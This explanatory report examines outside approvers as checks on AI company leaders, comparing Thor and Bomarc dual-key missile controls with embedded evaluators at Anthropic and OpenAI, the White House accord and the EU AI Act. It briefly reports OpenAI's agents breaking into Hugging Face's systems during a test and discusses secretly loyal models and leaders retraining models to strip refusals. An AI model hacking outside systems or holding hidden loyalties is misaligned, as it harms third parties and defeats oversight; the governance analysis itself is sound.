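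Anthropic distinguishes between its official decision-making and attempts by insiders to bypass it. Claude should withdraw its help from insiders who try this, which would include an executive who secretly retrained the model without the required approvals. If the leadership obtains every approval, however, it is using the official process, and Claude's duty not to resist retraining applies in full. The instruction to refuse illegitimate requests remains in force, but only for the version of the model that the company has not yet changed.

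Training a model to refuse can still make misconduct slower and more visible, because a leader who wants to remove the refusal may have to involve engineers, leave records or depart from a published document that employees and customers have read. These obstacles are worth having, but they shrink as AI takes over the training from people, since the leader may then need only to instruct one model to retrain the next.

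For this reason, proposals for AI companies increasingly name executives as people to guard against. In *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary of their paper, Kwon and colleagues advise developers to trust nobody by default with access to the training process, not even executives. Forethought's paper recommends security that holds against senior executives. According to the paper, a powerful leader could remove many of its proposed safeguards on the way to seizing power, but could not remove others, including government oversight, alone.

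## Approval held by a separate organization

From 1959 to 1963, Britain held a key to 60 American-built nuclear missiles, and the US president could not launch them without it. The British officer with the key was an outside approver, meaning one whom the leadership he checks cannot appoint, instruct, dismiss or bypass. He took his orders from the British government.

### Two governments, two keys

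The Thor missile carried a 1.44-megaton warhead up to 1,500 miles. Royal Air Force crews operated the missiles from bases in England, while American officers kept custody of the warheads. Twigge and Scott (2000), in *The Other Other Missiles of October*, describe a launch procedure that took about 15 minutes:

1. Each government sent its own order. The American one went from Strategic Air Command through an air division to the squadron, and the British one from the Air Ministry through Bomber Command.
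2. The crew checked the equipment and targets, drew back the missile's shelter and raised the missile upright.
3. They loaded the fuel. They could pause eight minutes before launch, with the missile upright but empty, or two minutes before launch, with it fueled.
4. After authenticated launch codes arrived, a British officer turned the key that launched the missile and an American officer turned the key that armed the warhead.

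Either government could prevent a nuclear strike by withholding its order. A British officer who didn't turn his key because London had sent no order was doing his job, unlike an American missile officer who refuses a president's order.

The written agreement gave Britain much less control over a launch than the key did. It made a launch "a matter for joint decision by the two governments", to be taken "in the light of the circumstances at the time". That wording is almost as open to interpretation as the later promise to consult allies "if time permits". However a US president interpreted the agreement, he would still have needed someone to turn the British key.

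Britain got the key partly because it owned the missiles and supplied the crews. In 1983, with American cruise missiles due to arrive, Lord Kennet asked the government what an equivalent British "finger on the safety catch" would cost. The minister replied with an estimate of the cost of providing 160 of the missiles (Hansard, 1983). Britain did not buy the missiles, which came with a promise of joint decision but no British key.

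The British veto on Thor was stronger than the American one. Only one American serviceman took part in a launch, so Twigge and Scott think it virtually inconceivable that the Americans could have overridden the British. They are less sure that the British could not have overridden the Americans, because the missiles never had the coded locks that Kennedy ordered for other weapons in Europe. In 1960 a British officer accidentally armed a Thor by leaning on the American keyway. Another recalled that devising ways around the two keys was "a game we all played", apparently to find faults rather than exploit them. Engineers seem to have fixed the problem by the Cuban missile crisis.

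The governments also weakened the American safeguard for the sake of speed. The missiles would have taken at least 24 hours to make ready if the warheads had been stored separately, so in May 1960 the governments decided to keep the warheads fitted. The US secretary of state, Christian Herter, was warned that "the only real control" left was one of the firing keys.

Giving a second organization a key does not determine who within it decides whether to use the key. Sir Kenneth Cross, the head of Bomber Command, recalled that he repeatedly failed to reach the Air Ministry during the Cuban missile crisis and had to act on his own initiative, though another senior officer remembered continuous contact. If Cross was right, a commander rather than the cabinet held Britain's veto for a time.

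Canada had a similar arrangement for Bomarc, an anti-aircraft missile with a nuclear warhead. John Diefenbaker's government acquired the missiles but could not agree whether to accept the warheads, which helped to bring it down in early 1963. His successor, Lester Pearson, accepted them. From the end of 1963 until 1972, American personnel guarded the warheads, and a launch required both a Canadian and an American officer. Bomarc had to reach bombers that were already on their way, so both governments evidently thought a second country's key could be fast enough for air defense. Turning a key takes only seconds, and although a government needs longer to decide whether to approve a launch, it can settle much of that decision in advance.

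### Five questions about any check on leadership

The Thor and Bomarc cases and the failures at Barings, FTX and Wirecard suggest five questions to ask about anyone who is supposed to check an organization's leaders.

1. Who appoints and dismisses the approver? London chose the British key holders, whereas Wirecard's executives chose the trustee who vouched for their money.
2. Who pays? Britain paid its own crews. An approver who depends on the organization's fees has a reason to avoid offending it, even if nobody threatens her.
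3. What can the approver see? A Thor officer only had to know whether his own government had sent an order. Someone judging whether an AI model is safe needs far more information, and most of it belongs to the company.
4. Can the approver block an act beforehand, or only report it afterward? A report can't recall a missile or a published set of model weights.
5. Can the leadership go around the approver? Bankman-Fried didn't have to persuade FTX's software to make an exception for Alameda, because his engineers could rewrite it.

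A bad answer to one question can undo good answers to the others. For example, an independent, well-informed approver with a veto is of little use if the leadership can carry out the same act through a subsidiary the rule doesn't cover.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with much the same access as its staff. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also give evaluators "employee-like access".

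Anthropic was the first to grant such access. On 15 October 2026, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had begun to receive it. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly object to those redactions.

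Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic has three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started in that tier.

According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic likens its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but concedes that the parallel is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank has to let its examiners in, whereas Anthropic invited METR and no law stops it from ending the invitation.

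METR depends less on AI companies for its funding than for its appointment. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free use of their models. In August 2026 METR said it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it could probably withstand losing a company's goodwill. By contrast, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Accenture therefore has more to lose than METR from a dispute with Anthropic.

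Two reports that METR published on 5 November give an idea of what an outsider with good access can achieve. They came from an earlier project, which Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish described as separate from the embedded program. After about 11 weeks with internal data and staff interviews, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but publicly contradicted the company by saying it thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

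But readers can't check much of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify, but argued that the details would help competitors speed up too.

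OpenAI announced its own program on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, choosing METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The terms are more restrictive than METR's at Anthropic. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its terms. Its staff get six weeks on site from early December, and OpenAI must approve each person. Transluce takes no fee. It can ask for more access, but OpenAI may refuse. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce calls this access "not comparable" to an employee's.

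Apollo Research has six people embedded at OpenAI for four months, but OpenAI decides which employees they may speak to. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). That would discourage an employee who wants to report an executive. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, also objected that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but pointed out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

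The most useful part of Transluce's agreement may be that it lets Transluce bypass the executives. Transluce will give its full, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take complaints about access to the same committee. If an executive has hidden something, people with authority over him may therefore learn of it, though they will decide whether to act.

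None of these evaluators can stop a training run or a release. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions.

### Voluntary audits, compulsory audits and a regulator

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of the text. Each company agrees to monitor its models, empower an internal team to check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board oversee all this.

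Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it also has no common testing method or government-appointed auditor, so each company can pick its own. Its clearest effect by December was to give companies a commitment to cite. OpenAI, for instance, says its embedded assessments support what it promised under the accord.

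The board committee could in principle do more than an auditor, since directors can usually dismiss a chief executive. This power is weaker at some companies than at others. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, controls most of the shareholder votes at Meta, so he can replace directors who oppose him.

An Illinois law requires outside audits starting in 2028. A chief executive can't withdraw from a law as they could from a voluntary agreement. But a legal requirement alone doesn't make an auditor effective. For example, German law required audits of Wirecard's accounts, and those audits were ineffective.

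The European Commission comes closest to being an outside approver. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the rules in the European Union's AI Act for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can require a company to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability or take it off the market. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

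A company doesn't need the Commission's permission first, though. It has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the Act's threshold for "systemic risk", and can then carry on training. The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations meet this threshold. It also largely exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, so a leader who wanted a powerful model only for his own company's use might never face a recall. By December 2026 the Commission had held its enforcement powers for four months.

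The table applies the five questions to each arrangement, with the first two combined.

| Check | Who appoints and pays | What it can see | Veto | How leadership could go around it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic invites; donors pay | Roughly what internal risk teams see, except architecture and some other data | None | End the invitation or redact evidence |
| OpenAI's four assessors | OpenAI chooses; METR and Transluce take no fee | Selected models, records and staff | None | Refuse access or narrow the scope |
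| White House accord | Each company chooses its auditor | Whatever the company and auditor agree | None | Ignore or leave the accord |
| Illinois audits | No audits due until 2028 | No audits due until 2028 | None before 2028 | Not by simply opting out |
| European Commission | EU institutions; public budget | Documents, the model and its source code | None before training or release; can restrict or recall a model later | Keep the model internal or out of the EU |

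### What a second key would require

For an AI company, a true second key would make it unlawful to begin certain training runs or releases until an outside body had agreed, and would also make it hard in practice to begin them without that agreement.

American drug regulation shows how the legal half can work. A company that wants to test a new drug on people has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and wait 30 days, during which the agency can halt the trial. The company then needs the FDA's approval before it sells the drug. An AI law could likewise require a regulator's decision before a large training run and another before release.

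Approval before training matters because a model can do harm before it is released. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked Hugging Face during a test. A leader who wanted a secretly loyal model for his own use also wouldn't ask to release it. But before training, the approver can't test the model because it doesn't exist yet. She has to judge the company's plans, its security and how its previous model behaved. So a sensible rule might let her attach conditions and stop the training run partway if the company breaks them.

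Politicians and at least one AI executive have proposed requiring AI companies to get permission from a separate organization. In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Senate committee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and be able to take licenses away. That September Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework that called for an independent body to license companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 would bar companies from deploying the most advanced systems unless they took part in a federal testing program. Altman had changed his position by then, telling senators in May 2025 that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for American leadership in AI.

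Cryptographers can divide a secret so that two parties must cooperate to use it. Suppose one digit of the key that unlocks a file is 7. The outside approver receives a random digit, say 4, and the company receives 3, so that the two add up to 7. (If the sum exceeds 9, the parties drop the 1 in front.) Someone who holds only the 3 learns nothing about the original digit, because every digit from 0 to 9 is still equally likely. If every digit is split this way and the key is long enough, neither party can open the file alone.

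This works well for protecting a finished model from thieves, but less well against the company that trained it, which had the weights before anyone locked them up and could have kept a copy. The Americans at the Thor bases didn't have this problem because they held the warheads from the start. For AI, the nearest equivalent to the warheads is computing power. If data center owners required an outside approver's consent before assigning more than a certain number of chips to a job, a company that rents its computers couldn't easily start a large run alone. A company that owns its data centers could, unless inspectors or the chips themselves enforced the limit.

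Training the model to refuse its developer's improper requests is no substitute, since the developer can retrain it.

### Leaks, delay and capture

Every outsider with access to a company's secrets is another person who might leak them. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Anthropic withholds its models' architecture from evaluators partly because they may also work for other companies. The METR team working with Anthropic must keep its work secret from METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects.

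Companies can reduce this risk by having approvers work on site, on company machines, and by limiting what they take away. A veto would also help approvers see the documents they need, even without a right to publish them. An approver who is refused a document can withhold her consent until she has read it, whereas an evaluator can only report the refusal.

Delay hurts a company more if its rivals do not have to wait. It also matters more as development accelerates. If a company now makes progress twice as fast as it did a year ago, a 30-day wait holds back as much progress as a 60-day wait did then. One answer is a fixed deadline like the FDA's, after which work may start unless the approver has objected. This protects companies from an agency that never replies, but an understaffed agency then approves work by default.

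Some changes, such as a repair to a dangerous flaw, shouldn't wait even a day. But if the company decides what counts as urgent, it can avoid the approval requirement by calling a change urgent. A better rule might let an emergency change take effect immediately but expire after a few days unless the approver agrees to it.

An approver may come to share the outlook or interests of the organization it checks, which economists call regulatory capture. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration had the legal power to refuse to certify the Boeing 737 MAX, but it left much of the certification work and judgment to Boeing employees. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people, after a flight-control system that the regulator had not fully understood pushed their noses down.

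AI evaluators face similar pressures. The post by thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion. In AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories asked that evaluators keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the companies and accept no payment that depends on their findings. OpenAI's protocols include conflict-of-interest disclosure and cooling-off periods. Legislators could go further for a body with a veto by funding it through a levy on all the companies, giving its heads fixed terms and banning them from joining those companies soon afterward. Such rules slow capture, but they can't give an agency expertise that only the companies have.

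Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an independent investigation would not leave the final say on so much to OpenAI. This criticism is fair, but limited access still has some value. An evaluator who gets it now can say publicly what the company withheld, and legislators who later write a law will know what to demand.

### When the government is the party to be checked

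A government license could restrain the head of an AI company who wants to misuse a model. It would do little if the president wants the same thing, or if the two are working together. An agency head whom the president can dismiss is no more independent than a cabinet officer certifying a launch order. Even a law limiting dismissal may not protect an agency's independence. In March 2025 Trump dismissed both Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, although Congress had limited the grounds on which a president could remove them.

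The government could also abuse a veto. It could hold up a release until a company changed how its chatbot answered political questions, or dropped its objections to a military contract. Requiring the government to publish its reasons and letting companies appeal quickly to a court would make this harder, but a company that needs many approvals may prefer to give in quietly.

Thor avoided the problem because the two keys belonged to different governments. The closest equivalent for an American AI company today is the European Commission, whose members neither the company nor the US president can appoint or dismiss. The Commission could also abuse its power, for example to favor European companies, and it can block a model only from the European market.

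Requiring consent from two independent bodies would protect against either one wrongly approving a dangerous release, but it would also block more safe releases. Suppose each body wrongly approves 10 percent of dangerous releases and wrongly blocks 10 percent of safe ones. If their errors are independent, together they let through only 1 percent of the dangerous releases but block 19 percent of the safe ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to release a dangerous model than to block a safe one. It probably wouldn't be for an ordinary chatbot update, so such a rule makes sense only for a few models that could do exceptional harm.

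It is also unclear why a powerful government would agree to it. The United States accepted a British key because it wanted bases in Britain, within range of the Soviet Union. A country that supplies something essential to AI might be able to bargain in the same way. The Netherlands, for instance, has ASML, the only company that makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips. But a British officer could stop a missile that was already fueled, while withholding new machines would only affect chips made months or years later.
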